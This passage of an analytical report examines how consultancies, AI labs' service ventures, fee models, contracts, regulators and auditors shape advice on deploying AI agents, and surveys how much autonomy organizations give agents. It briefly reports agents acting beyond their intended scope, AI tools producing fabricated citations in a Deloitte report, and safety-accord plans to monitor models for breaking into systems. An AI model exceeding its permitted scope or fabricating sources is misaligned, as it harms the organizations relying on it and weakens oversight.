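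Partners rise through three tiers, Select, Advanced and Elite, based on sales performance, technical capability, joint selling with OpenAI and deployment experience. In *OpenAI Seeks ‘Both Large And Small’ Partners* (Haranas, 2026), Kapase stressed the "high technical bar" and said OpenAI cared more about the quality of its partners than their number. A client can therefore treat Elite status as evidence that a firm knows the product, but also that it sells a lot of it. A consultant who persuades the manufacturer to wait a year earns no credit for sales, and OpenAI doesn't list clients' results as a separate criterion.

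### Consultancies that own part of a vendor's service company

In May, OpenAI (2026) launched the OpenAI Deployment Company with more than $4 billion from 19 investment firms, consultancies and systems integrators. The investors include McKinsey, Capgemini and Bain & Company, and TPG, a private equity firm, leads the group. Private equity firms own many companies that could become customers, and OpenAI says its partners in the venture sponsor more than 2,000 businesses. OpenAI owns most of the Deployment Company and controls it.

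The Deployment Company sends out forward deployed engineers, vendor employees who build and install systems inside a customer's organization. The data company Palantir made this approach well known. A typical project starts with a study of where AI could create the most value. The engineers and the client's managers then choose a few workflows. The engineers build the systems and connect them to the client's data, tools and controls. To staff these projects from the start, OpenAI agreed to buy Tomoro, a consulting and engineering firm that had about 150 such specialists and had worked for Tesco and Virgin Atlantic.

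At the manufacturer, such an engineer might enter the payment limit that the board approved, or might have suggested that limit to the board. Few people the company could hire would know as much about the model's weaknesses. But the initial study is meant to find where the client should use AI, on the assumption that it should use it somewhere.

OpenAI also promises that its engineers can build for the abilities of its future models. This could save a client from paying for a workaround that the next model makes unnecessary. But the client's system would then be designed around a product the client can't test yet, which may make it harder to move to another lab's model.

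The investors' terms are unusual. Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* reports a guaranteed minimum return of 17.5% and a cap on their profits. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI closes The Deployment Company* (2026), the guarantee is 17.5% a year over five years, and OpenAI covers any shortfall. On $4 billion, that comes to $700 million a year. The Next Web describes the guarantee as being for the private equity backers, so the consultancies may have different terms. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention a guarantee.

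If McKinsey's stake does carry a guaranteed minimum return and a cap, it gives the firm less reason to promote agents than ordinary shares would. McKinsey would receive the minimum even if few clients signed up, and would gain nothing more once profits exceeded the cap. OpenAI would have a stronger incentive to promote agents, because it would have to cover the minimum and it also sells the models.

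Axios's generous explanation of why consultancies invested is that they may learn more about OpenAI's technology and plans, which they can share with clients. Its cynical explanation is that OpenAI may have persuaded them to help fund a business that will replace them. Both could be true, since a consultancy that expects to lose installation work to a lab might want a share of the lab's income from that work.

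### AI labs as advisers

Anthropic announced a services company with the investment firms Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs a week before OpenAI announced its own. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) lists mid-sized manufacturers among the companies that could benefit from its Claude models but lack the staff to build and run systems that use them. A small team first works out where Claude could help a client most. The services company's engineers then build the system with Anthropic's staff and support it over the long term.

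*Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry* (Lichtenberg, 2026) put the venture's committed capital at about $1.5 billion and gave a reason for a lab to enter this business: companies spend six dollars on services for every dollar on software. The venture bought Fractional AI, a San Francisco firm that builds AI systems for clients, and took the name Ode with Anthropic in July (Hellman & Friedman, 2026). According to Verdict, it planned to start mainly with companies that its founding investors own.

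A similar company is planned for Europe. *Anthropic and Hg reportedly plan AI consultancy for European firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic and the London private equity firm Hg were planning a consultancy with offices in London and Berlin, which would mainly serve business software companies and other white-collar industries. Hg already has about 150 AI specialists who help the companies it owns. On November 3, HgCapital Trust (2026), an investment trust that Hg manages, confirmed that Hg had agreed to invest in the new company, with participation from Anthropic and individual investors.

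| | Who puts in money | What the adviser gains if clients deploy more |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Alliances | The consultancies, for their own OpenAI teams | More redesign and integration work |
| OpenAI's partner program | OpenAI, $150 million for training, marketing and delivery | Progress toward a higher tier, besides its fees |
| OpenAI Deployment Company | Investors, more than $4 billion; OpenAI reportedly up to $1.5 billion | Fees for the company, higher returns for investors up to a cap, and more model use for OpenAI |
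| Ode with Anthropic | Its investors, about $1.5 billion | Fees for Ode, a more valuable stake for investors, and more Claude use for Anthropic |
| Hg venture | Hg's funds, Anthropic and individual investors; terms undisclosed | Probably the same as for Ode |

In all five arrangements, clients pay for the projects. When a private equity firm owns the client, it may also own part of the adviser. Suppose such a firm owns the whole pump manufacturer and 10% of a services company, and the manufacturer pays that company $500,000 for an invoice agent. If the services company keeps 20% of the fee as profit, the owner's share is only $10,000, too little to justify approving a bad project. But if investors value the services company at five times its yearly revenue, the fee adds $2.5 million to its value, including $250,000 for the owner. If the agent then recovers only half its cost, the manufacturer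 loses $250,000 but the owner roughly breaks even.

The manufacturer's finance chief might also find it hard to refuse an adviser that the owner recommends. The Next Web calls the companies owned by the Deployment Company's backers a "captive" customer base. But an owner with 50 companies can compare how the same agent performs at several of them, and has a strong reason to stop projects that lose money.

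### Which fees reward fewer approvals

An AI lab that charges by usage earns more when agents do more work, but not necessarily when they act without approval. An invoice agent that drafts 10,000 payments for a clerk to approve uses the model about as much as one that makes the payments itself. The lab benefits from autonomy mainly if waiting for approval limits how much work a client gives the agent.

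An adviser's fee can depend much more directly on how much human review a process includes. Consultancies traditionally charge for time, but under an outcome fee they are paid for each result or receive a share of the savings. A managed-service provider runs the process itself, often for a fixed price per transaction, and keeps whatever it doesn't spend, including any money saved on human review.

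The earlier example of 10,000 invoices shows how these contracts can favor different review policies. With reviews at $2 each and a loss of $100 per missed error, reviewing only the flagged 10% was the cheapest policy for the manufacturer. Suppose the manufacturer currently spends $80,000 a year handling these invoices, and a consultancy charges $200 an hour to install an agent. The work takes 300 hours if there is no review, 320 if clerks review everything, and 400 if the consultancy has to design and test a flag.

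| What the adviser earns | No review | Flagged 10% reviewed | Full review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly fee | $60,000 | $80,000 | $64,000 |
| $2 for each invoice that no person handles | $20,000 | $18,000 | $0 |
| 20% of savings, after the cost of errors | $12,000 | $13,280 | $10,800 |
| 20% of savings, if nobody counts the errors | $16,000 | $15,600 | $12,000 |
| Managed service at $5 per invoice, client bears errors | $50,000 | $48,000 | $30,000 |
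| Managed service at $5 per invoice, provider bears errors | $30,000 | $36,400 | $24,000 |

The managed-service rows show what the provider has left after paying for reviews and, in the last row, for errors. The provider would still have to pay for the agent.

A consultancy paid by the hour earns more when its work takes longer. It earns the most from the policy that suits the manufacturer, but only because designing the flag takes the most time. It would earn even more by adding unnecessary controls. Such an adviser may therefore recommend too much review as easily as too little.

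An adviser paid for every invoice that no person handles has an incentive to promote autonomy whether or not the agent is accurate. Paying the adviser a share of the savings works better if losses from errors are subtracted first. But an error found a year later won't reduce a fee the client has already paid, and if no errors are found, the adviser earns the most when there is no review.

Under a managed service, the provider decides how many clerks to employ. If the manufacturer pays for mistakes, the provider earns an extra $2 for each review it skips. If the provider pays for them, its interests match the manufacturer's in this example, but it might want a higher price for taking the risk or refuse to cover a single $50,000 mistake.

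### Clients' pressure on fees

Clients are pushing consultancies away from charging for time. *Konsulter blir överflödiga när bolag tar hem arbetet* (Stenlund, 2026) reports from Sweden that companies around the world want lower prices, different fee models and smaller teams. New AI tools let them do parts of large IT projects that once required many consultants. The Irish Times' *Consultants head for a showdown with their own clients* (2026) describes pressure on Accenture and the Big Four to deliver savings. In France, *Le crépuscule des géants du conseil* (Pavanello, 2026) argues that AI reduces billable time, which benefits small firms, but that human expertise and an outsider's responsibility keep their value.

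The large firms are still growing, but more of their growth now depends on AI. Ward-Brennan (2026) reported in *Why consulting giants aren't quaking at Anthropic's new AI venture* that the Big Four's UK revenue rose by roughly 2% over the last financial year even though general consulting declined. The growth came from mandatory regulatory work and advice on AI and technology. A firm that relies on AI work for growth has more to lose by telling clients that they don't need an agent.

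Accenture is training "reinvention deployed engineers" and plans to link the fees for their work to the client's business results instead of the months of labor they supply, according to *コンサルティング会社のAIへの対応は?!!* (田熊, 2026), a blog post that draws on the Japanese magazine Nikkei Computer. Accenture says a vendor's forward deployed engineers aim to get AI into use, while its own engineers aim to make the client more valuable with AI and other technology.

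Paying advisers for results could help clients, because it gives advisers less reason to prolong a project. But the measure of results has to count mistakes. If a manufacturer negotiates a lower fee and agrees to measure success by the hours its clerks save, it may pay less for advice that favors removing the clerks' approvals.

### What the ties may do to the advice

Close ties can improve a consultant's advice. A consultant with access to the lab's product team might hear about a new model early enough to retest the confidence threshold below which invoices go to a clerk. The manufacturer also couldn't easily hire engineers like those at Ode or the Deployment Company, and one careful installation may be more useful than several independent opinions from people who have never built an agent.

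Many consultancies also work with several labs. Tom Quinn noted on the news site Digit that all four firms in the Frontier Alliances already had deals with OpenAI's rivals, including Anthropic, Google and Mistral. Accenture and PwC belong to both OpenAI's and Anthropic's partner networks. These firms can recommend whichever model suits the client, and they depend less on any one lab. A lab's own service company has less freedom to choose because it exists to install that lab's models.

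A consultancy that works with several AI labs still has an incentive to recommend deploying an agent. A simple rule that pays every invoice matching its order and delivery record might be enough for the manufacturer, but it would earn the consultancy little credit with any of the labs. Concern for its reputation works against this incentive, because a client whose agent pays suppliers twice is unlikely to hire the firm again. McKinsey has also advised companies to use simple automation for routine work.

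The announcements and news reports about these deals don't compare recommendations from advisers with and without such ties, so they can't show that the money changes the advice. Bain was already warning companies against waiting in 2025, before it invested in the Deployment Company, which suggests that the investment didn't create its enthusiasm. But when OpenAI launched its partner program, a Bain executive told Haranas that the two companies had a long-standing partnership, so the 2025 advice wasn't free of ties.

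A researcher could test whether these ties affect advice by giving the same invoice problem to firms with different ties and comparing whether they recommend an agent, what payment limit they suggest and how much review they want. The manufacturer can do a small version of this when it asks for bids. It could have each bidder list its investments in AI vendors and the payments or sales credit it would receive from them, and price a solution without an agent alongside the one it prefers. It could also ask each bidder what payment limit it would choose if the bidder had to cover the losses from wrong payments.

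## Contracts, regulators and auditors as checks on advice and sales claims

Few bidders will agree to cover the manufacturer's losses from wrong payments. If the advice is bad, the manufacturer can ask for a refund or sue. Regulators can punish a vendor for false claims, and an outside auditor may find a weak control before it causes a loss.

### What contracts exclude

Consulting and software contracts usually cap the provider's liability, often at the fees the client has paid. They commonly exclude indirect losses, such as lost sales, and many state that the client did not rely on anything outside the written contract. The last clause matters for AI agents because vendors make many of their boldest claims in presentations and on product pages.

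Suppose a consultancy charges the pump manufacturer $64,000 to install an invoice agent and caps its liability at that fee. If the agent pays $400,000 to a fraudster, the manufacturer can recover at most 16% of its loss from the consultancy, even if it proves the consultancy configured the agent badly. The AI model's provider may owe nothing. According to the legal publisher Mondaq, most providers of public generative AI tools exclude liability for their output, though a negotiated business contract may offer more protection.

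The law sometimes caps a consultancy's liability. Deloitte (2025) states on its Australian letterhead that its liability is limited by a scheme approved under professional standards legislation. Such schemes cap the damages that members of a profession may have to pay, provided they carry insurance and meet their association's standards.

Liability caps have a reasonable purpose, since a firm that could lose millions on a $64,000 job would charge much more or refuse the work. But if the manufacturer raises the agent's payment limit from $5,000 to $50,000, a single mistake can cost the manufacturer ten times as much, while the consultancy's maximum loss stays the same.

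A contract's cap on damages may not protect a supplier that lied to win the work. The British broadcaster BSkyB hired the technology company EDS in 2000 to build a customer management system. In 2010 the High Court in London found that EDS had won the work partly by lying about having properly analyzed how long it would take. The contract limited damages to £30 million, but the limit did not apply to fraud, and EDS settled for £318 million. A client would find it much harder to prove that a consultant lied in predicting that agents would save 60% of the client's clerks' time, because BSkyB only had to disprove a statement about what EDS had already done.

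### Lawsuits over failed ERP projects

FoxMeyer, a drug wholesaler with about $5 billion in yearly sales, went bankrupt in 1996 after installing SAP's R/3. In 1998 its bankruptcy trustee sued SAP and the integrator, Andersen Consulting, for $500 million each. The trustee said R/3 could process only about 10,000 order lines a night, compared with 420,000 on the old mainframe. But FoxMeyer had also cut its prices and opened an automated warehouse that didn't work properly, which made it hard to establish how much of the damage the software had caused. SAP settled in 2004 for an undisclosed amount.

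Marin County, California, sued Deloitte in 2010 for $30 million over an SAP system that had gone live four years earlier. The county accused Deloitte of using the project to train inexperienced consultants it had presented as experts. Deloitte replied that it had met its obligations and that county officials had approved its work. The county settled for $3.9 million in 2013, after spending about $5 million on lawyers.

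Both cases settled, so no court decided whether the advice had been bad, and other clients learned little that would help them choose an adviser. The threat of a lawsuit may still have made integrators more careful, but the settlements are not evidence either way.

The manufacturer would be in a stronger position if its contract contained a testable promise. For example, the contract could let it withhold a third of the fee until the agent correctly handles at least 99% of 500 old invoices, and keep that money if the agent fails. Marin County, by contrast, had to sue for money it had already spent.

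### Vendors' lawsuits against Gartner

Vendors have also challenged analysts' rankings in court. ZL Technologies, which sold email archiving software, sued Gartner for defamation and false advertising in 2009 after Gartner placed it among the niche players in a Magic Quadrant. A federal court in California dismissed the case, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2011. NetScout, which sold network monitoring tools, sued in Connecticut in 2014 after Gartner ranked it as a challenger rather than a leader. NetScout alleged that Gartner favored vendors that bought its services. The state's supreme court ruled for Gartner in 2020.

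In both cases, the judges treated a vendor's place on the chart as an opinion, which US law protects because nobody can prove it true or false. A vendor could still sue if Gartner invented a fact about the company, such as a bankruptcy. But a rating for "completeness of vision" isn't such a fact, so the courts never had to decide whether Gartner had rated the products well.

This protection also helps buyers. Bob, the Gartner analyst who doubted SoftCo's ability to execute, might have kept his doubts to himself if SoftCo could have sued over them. But a buyer who chose a bad product because of its ranking would also have little chance of winning a lawsuit against Gartner. Gartner states in a notice printed with its research that the research consists of opinions and carries no warranty.

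### Deloitte's refund to the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to check whether its IT system for automating penalties for welfare recipients worked as intended. The contract was originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive.

Deloitte's final report, dated July 4, 2025, cited sources that did not exist. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents released under FOI* include an inquiry from a journalist who had heard about the errors from a welfare academic. The report cited two books that the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford never wrote and an article by Carolyn Adams that apparently does not exist. It also gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney, which criticized excessive welfare conditions, and cited it to support a point about software design. Paoli (2025)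 reported that the report also contained a fabricated quote from a federal court judgment.

Deloitte explained the errors in a September 2 letter that the Department of Finance later released. The employment department had allowed Deloitte to use a ChatGPT-based tool to analyze the system's code. Deloitte's staff had also used AI to shorten a summary of the court case and complete the citations. They reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

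Deloitte wrote that it had told the employment department what caused the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary there, replied that Deloitte had never attributed them to AI, and asked for the final installment back. Deloitte repaid the installment of A$97,587, about 22% of the contract. In October its Australian chief executive apologized and acknowledged that the firm had not followed appropriate review processes.

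Deloitte also corrected the report after a review led by its own chief risk officer, and maintained that the findings and recommendations were unaffected. This may be true, because much of the work analysed code and did not depend on law journals. The refund reduced what the department paid, but the department still had to rely on Deloitte's judgment that the findings were sound, unless it paid someone else to repeat the work.

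The refund was a small penalty. If clients detected such errors in one report out of ten, a firm that refunded 22% of its fee each time would lose an average of about A$9,800 on a contract this size, which could be less than the cost of carefully checking every source. The damage to Deloitte's reputation was probably a stronger deterrent, since newspapers around the world covered the case. Accounting Times reported that the Department of Finance was investigating whether Deloitte had breached the government's code of conduct for suppliers, and that the department had asked other agencies about the firm's work. According to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025), officials were reviewing Deloitte's place on a list of approved suppliers by December 2025.

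### What the Australian government changed

The Department of Finance rewrote the templates that agencies use to hire consultants. An agency now either forbids AI or consents to it. If it consents, bidders must explain which AI systems they would use, how, and how much. The winning bidder may use only the systems the agency approves, and must check their output and keep detailed records.

According to the Oberon Review, the Australian Government planned standard contract clauses making consultants fully responsible for their work "regardless of whether generative AI is used". *Appendix A* to the government's AI plan set early 2026 as the date for adding clauses on accountability and transparency.

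These changes address the undisclosed use of AI better than the invented references. An agency that knows a consultant used AI for citations can check them itself. But Deloitte's staff had already been trained and had reviewed the output, so a clause requiring review may not catch many more errors unless someone tests how well the reviewers perform.

The Department of Finance noted in its briefing *Integrity in Procurement* (2026) that three reports to the Senate on large consultancy contracts had shown no breaches of the supplier code. These public reports would probably have missed the Deloitte case, because they cover contracts worth A$2 million or more, over four times the value of Deloitte's.

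Similar errors have appeared elsewhere. Stanciuc (2026), in *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*, reported in October that the state of Western Australia wanted its money back for a Deloitte report on universities that had fake references and wrong sums. Wrong sums are potentially more serious than fake references because a client may base a decision on them. Tech Newsday's *Ottawa stands by $1.1 million Deloitte contract despite firm’s AI citation errors* reports that a Canadian province paid Deloitte nearly $1.6 million for a report that cited a fabricated article. The federal government kept its own contract with the firm but now requires suppliers to disclose AI use in advance.

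Governments can impose a much larger penalty by refusing to hire a firm. KPMG agreed not to bid for new Australian federal work until September 30, 2026, after concerns about its use of confidential client information, according to the Department of Finance's *Procurement of goods and services from KPMG*. PwC had accepted a similar ban after a breach of confidentiality during consultations on tax law. That ban ended in July 2025, but the department thought PwC was unlikely to win significant government work for another four years. A single manufacturer has no comparable power over a global consultancy, but it can ask a bidder's earlier clients whether they would hire the firm again.

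### Regulators and false claims about AI

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against companies that deceive customers, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) acts against those that mislead investors. Both have brought cases over exaggerated claims about AI.

| Company | What it claimed | What the regulator found or alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, an investment adviser (SEC, 2024) | Its AI used clients' data to choose investments | It lacked the capabilities it advertised | $225,000 penalty |
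| Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company (SEC, 2025) | Its voice agent removed the need for people to take drive-through orders | The vast majority of orders needed human help | An order to stop violating the law, but no fine |
| DoNotPay, an online legal service (FTC, 2025) | Its "robot lawyer" could do a human lawyer's work | It had never tested whether the service performed as well as a lawyer | $193,000, notices to past subscribers and limits on future claims |

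Presto's case is the closest to agent washing. The company presented a system with a human in the loop as one that needed no human. Restaurants may have been satisfied with the orders, but anyone who believed the claim would have overestimated how much labor the product saved. The SEC could disprove the claim because it is possible to check whether a person had to step in on an order. The manufacturer can ask an invoice agent's vendor to state in writing what share of invoices need human intervention, including by the vendor's own staff.

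The SEC acted against Presto to protect investors, so its order did not compensate restaurants. The FTC can act for small businesses, and in August 2025 it sued Air AI, which had sold them a conversational agent that it said could replace human sales staff. The FTC alleged that some buyers had lost as much as $250,000.

Regulators have more difficulty with vague claims and forecasts. No law defines an "AI agent", so a vendor can often call a chatbot an agent without making a claim anyone can disprove. US securities law also protects many predictions with adequate warnings. Neither agency is likely to pursue a consultancy that calls agents inevitable or predicts that they could resolve up to 80% of incidents.

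Enforcement also depends on politics. The FTC announced its action against DoNotPay together with four other AI cases in September 2024. In December 2025, under an administration that wanted to remove burdens on AI companies, the FTC set aside its order in one of those four cases, against the writing tool Rytr. The number of cases is also tiny compared with the thousands of agent vendors Gartner counted.

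### Outside auditors for six AI developers

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The accord asks for four layers of control over frontier models, the most capable ones (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Companies would monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team would check these controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator would assess them, and a committee of independent directors would oversee the process.

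Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The auditors have no deadline to finish. The companies' minimum internal standards are not due until January 31, so an auditor could start work a month before there are standards to check against.

The accord covers companies that develop AI but not the organizations that deploy their agents. An auditor might examine how OpenAI prevents a model from hacking, but wouldn't examine the manufacturer's payment limit or whether its clerks read the invoices they approve. Microsoft, which sells the Payables Agent, isn't among the six signatories. If a vendor quoted a favorable audit of a model in a sales presentation, the audit would be evidence only about the model and wouldn't cover the agent built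 on it.

Critics object that the accord doesn't define "independent." Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, writes that the accord doesn't specify who may conduct an assessment or how to handle conflicts of interest. One developer could hire a demanding auditor while another hired the firm that had designed its controls, and both would have kept their promise. An auditor could also agree to examine only a few safeguards, and customers might mistake the result for approval of the whole system.

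Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance and could benefit if stricter qualifications kept out cheaper competitors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), by Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN, makes this commercial interest explicit in its summary, which argues that a credible market protects the public and keeps careful auditors from "being undercut by those who don't" do the work properly. The objection is still sound, because anyone can read the accord and see that the definitions are missing.

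The manufacturer could learn more from a new assessment that Desai describes, offered jointly by the American accountants' professional body and AIUC, an organization that certifies AI agents. It combines a standard examination of a technology company's controls with technical tests of its agents every quarter. That frequency would suit products whose models change often, though the manufacturer would still have to test the agent with its own approval rules.

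### When one firm advises and audits

The Big Four accounting firms sell advice on AI and could also benefit from demand for AI audits. *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026) presents EY's guidance on how directors can oversee AI more actively. EY lists the article under audit, and one of the article's four authors is a risk consulting partner.

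Combining the two businesses has advantages, since people who have built controls know where controls tend to fail. Desai argues that AI assessments need both technical and audit expertise. But a firm that checks controls it designed has a reason to overlook its own mistakes. Even if the auditors didn't design the controls themselves, a harsh report could lose their colleagues a client. If PwC audited OpenAI's or Anthropic's controls, it would be judging a business partner.

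Financial auditors have faced this problem too. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services, including consulting. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars firms that audit the financial statements of US-listed companies from selling those companies several other services, including the design and installation of financial information systems. The law doesn't apply to auditors who only review AI safety controls. Accountants' professional standards also require independence for formal assurance work, but the accord lets a company hire an "evaluator" who isn't an accountant.

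Australia has gone further in managing such conflicts when its agencies hire consultants. The Australian Government (2025) requires suppliers to declare conflicts of interest, and agencies must check for conflicts at the start and write a plan for any they find. The government decided against a central register of breaches. A Treasury review of how to regulate accounting, auditing and consulting firms was still open in December 2025.

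The manufacturer may face the same conflict when an accounting firm audits its annual accounts. Auditors commonly test whether a company authorizes its payments properly, so they could notice that an agent had been paying invoices above its limit. If the accounting firm had also installed the agent, it would be checking its own work, and the manufacturer would do better to hire separate firms for the two jobs.

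## How much autonomy organizations give AI agents in practice

An auditor who tests the manufacturer's payments can see in the logs what its agent did without approval, but nobody has such records for organizations in general. The evidence comes from interviews, surveys and one AI lab's usage data, and most of it shows that people were still checking much of what agents did in late 2025. Surveys from autumn 2026 suggest that agents now have more authority, but their questions differ from those in the earlier surveys.

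### Measurements from late 2025 and early 2026

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Its main survey results cover 86 systems in production or in pilots. Of these, 68% ran at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% ran fewer than five.

Only 60 people answered the question about steps, so the 68% represents about 41 systems. With a random sample of 60, the true share could be from 56% to 80%. This sample wasn't random, because the researchers recruited respondents through Berkeley events, an online course and their own professional networks. The step count also measures only how long an agent works alone, not how much it is allowed to do.

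Pan and colleagues also write that 74% of deployed agents depend primarily on human evaluation. That figure comes from 31 answers, and respondents could choose several methods. About 23 of them used human checks, but the figure doesn't show that they relied on these most. The checks include tests during development as well as approvals in live use, so the figure doesn't mean that a person approved the actions of 74% of agents.

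Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed had their agents follow a sequence of tasks that people had laid out in advance. For example, an agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It works out how to do each task but can't change the overall goal. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in an isolated environment with automated tests.

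In *Agentic AI in Industry*, Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies about software development. They rated each company by its most advanced practice in regular use, on a scale from 0 (employees use AI on their own initiative) to 5 (agents monitor, repair and rewrite software themselves). Seven companies were at level 1, where AI assistants help programmers. Four were at level 2, where agents take on limited tasks such as reviewing code. One was at level 3, where people direct several agents that pass work to one another. The researchers recruited people who already knew AI well, so typical software teams may have been lower on the scale.

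Dynatrace's *The pulse of agentic AI* (2026) reports that people verify 69% of AI agents' decisions. In November and December 2025, Dynatrace, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, surveyed 919 leaders at companies with at least $100 million in revenue. It is unclear whether the 69% is a share of decisions or of respondents, because the report first gives it as a share of decisions, then states that people validate decisions "for more than two-thirds of respondents". Only 47% of respondents listed human review of outputs as a validation method.

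The press release is also confusing because it states that only 13% of organizations use fully autonomous agents. In the full report, 13% build *only* autonomous agents and another 64% build both autonomous and supervised ones. This means 77% build at least some autonomous agents, so the same survey could support a headline about caution or one about autonomy.

*The Enterprise AI Playbook* (Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson, 2026) studied 51 AI deployments at 41 organizations. In 46% of them, a person worked with the AI and reviewed or approved each output. In 34%, AI did more than 80% of the work and people checked exceptions or final outputs. In the remaining 20%, or ten cases, agents completed multi-step tasks without a person. The study included only successful deployments, so these shares don't show how common each arrangement is or how often it fails. The interview dates are also uncertain,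 because the methods section gives August 2025 to February 2026 but the chapter on agents gives August 2024 to January 2025.

Usage data aren't distorted by people misremembering or exaggerating. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers nearly a million tool calls (individual actions that agents take through software) by customers using its Claude models. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic couldn't see whether a person reviewed the work later in the customer's systems. Almost half the calls came from software engineering, and finance accounted for at most a few percent.

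Anthropic studied whole sessions of Claude Code, its programming agent. New users let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action (human in the loop) toward monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed (human on the loop). But people who dislike an agent rarely reach 750 sessions, so some of the difference may reflect which users stayed rather than a change in their behavior.

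### Surveys from autumn 2026

The newest surveys measure what agents are allowed to do rather than how often people check them. EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), published on December 3, reports that 41% of organizations let agents make or approve material business decisions. According to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026), EY and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,754 business and government leaders, and only 6% said they could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them.

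In the spring 2025 survey by Ransbotham and colleagues, 10% of respondents agreed that AI systems had decision-making authority. The rise to 41% in EY's survey is probably partly real, but the two surveys had different respondents and question wording. EY also sells help with controls, so it has a commercial interest in reporting a wide gap between authority and control.

In a survey of 3,600 decision-makers, over half said their AI could act on its own (Pogorelec, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, 2026). IBM and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,667 executives between April and June, and 48% said agents act across workflows, while 75% said governance, risk or compliance had delayed action by AI (EconoTimes, *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions*, 2026).

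One series moved the other way. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that 56% of respondents from organizations that deploy autonomous agents let them make certain changes to live software after automated checks alone, or planned to within a year. That was the figure in August, down from 75% in July. Attitudes rarely change that much in a month, so the two groups of respondents may have differed. The 56% also includes companies that only plan to allow such changes.

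Companies have reasons to pull back. Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, reports that almost two-thirds of enterprises in a survey by the analyst firm EMA had seen agents go beyond what they were meant to do. EY's Chinese-language press release reports that 99% of organizations had at least one agent problem or near miss in the past year. A company with one near miss counts the same in that figure as a company with a hundred wrong payments.

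| Source | When | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | April–November 2025 | Steps before a person steps in, 60 systems | 68% ran at most ten |
| Dynatrace | November–December 2025 | Leaders' answers about agents' decisions | People verify 69% |
| Anthropic | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Nearly a million tool calls | 73% appeared to have a human in the loop |
| Pereira and colleagues | Probably August 2025–February 2026 | 51 successful deployments | 46% had a person review each output; 20% used agents without one |
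| Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues | Published May 2026 | Most advanced regular practice at 12 companies | Seven at level 1, four at level 2, one at level 3 |
| Plumb | August 2026 | Changes to live software without human review | 56% allowed or planned them |
| EY | Published December 2026 | Agents' authority over material decisions | 41% allowed it |

### How practice compares with the advice

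In late 2025, organizations' use of AI agents was closer to the cautious passages in advisers' reports than to the headlines. Bain had expected human-in-the-loop applications to remain the practical choice for years, and so far they have. Microsoft had described a last phase in which agents run whole processes, but at the one company that Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues placed at level 3, people still had to judge whether the agents' output made sense.

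Dynatrace's 69% figure covers only decisions that agents already make, so it doesn't help to check Gartner's forecast that agents will make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions by 2028.

Pereira and colleagues found a median productivity gain of 71% where people reviewed only exceptions or a small sample, and 30% where they approved every output. Advisers who recommend fewer approvals can cite these figures, but the researchers acknowledge that the comparison partly reflects the choice of tasks, since companies mostly dropped routine approval for high-volume work with errors that are easy to correct. Field service had an average gain of 80% even though a person typically approved every output, compared with 50% for claims processing, where people typically saw only exceptions.

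One of their cases resembles the pump manufacturer's. A logistics company receives more than 100,000 repair invoices a year by email, fax and phone. Its new system reads them and enters the data into Microsoft's ERP software, and two people now do work that once took seven. The system reached 85% accuracy. If that means 85% of invoices, at least 15,000 a year contain a mistake, and it is unclear from the case study who finds them. The company's president was content with 80% because clearing the backlog mattered more. Much of the improvement came before the company used any AI, when staff cut 750 overlapping invoice templates to a few hundred.

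Some recent advice still sets targets before there is evidence to support them. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) offers large organizations a roadmap to "Level 4" autonomy and aims to cut routine manual work by more than 75%. Goujon, chief technology officer of IBM Consulting France, labels such figures as design targets and states that none of the book's values comes from a documented pilot. A finance chief could better judge other advisers' forecasts if they were labeled the same way.

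### The reasons practitioners give

In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 38% of practitioners ranked core technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top challenge, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. Teams responded by limiting what agents could do. One agent that investigates software failures can write reports for engineers but can't change the live system. Two teams had a second model score each answer, sent low-scoring answers to experts and also checked a random sample of the high-scoring ones.

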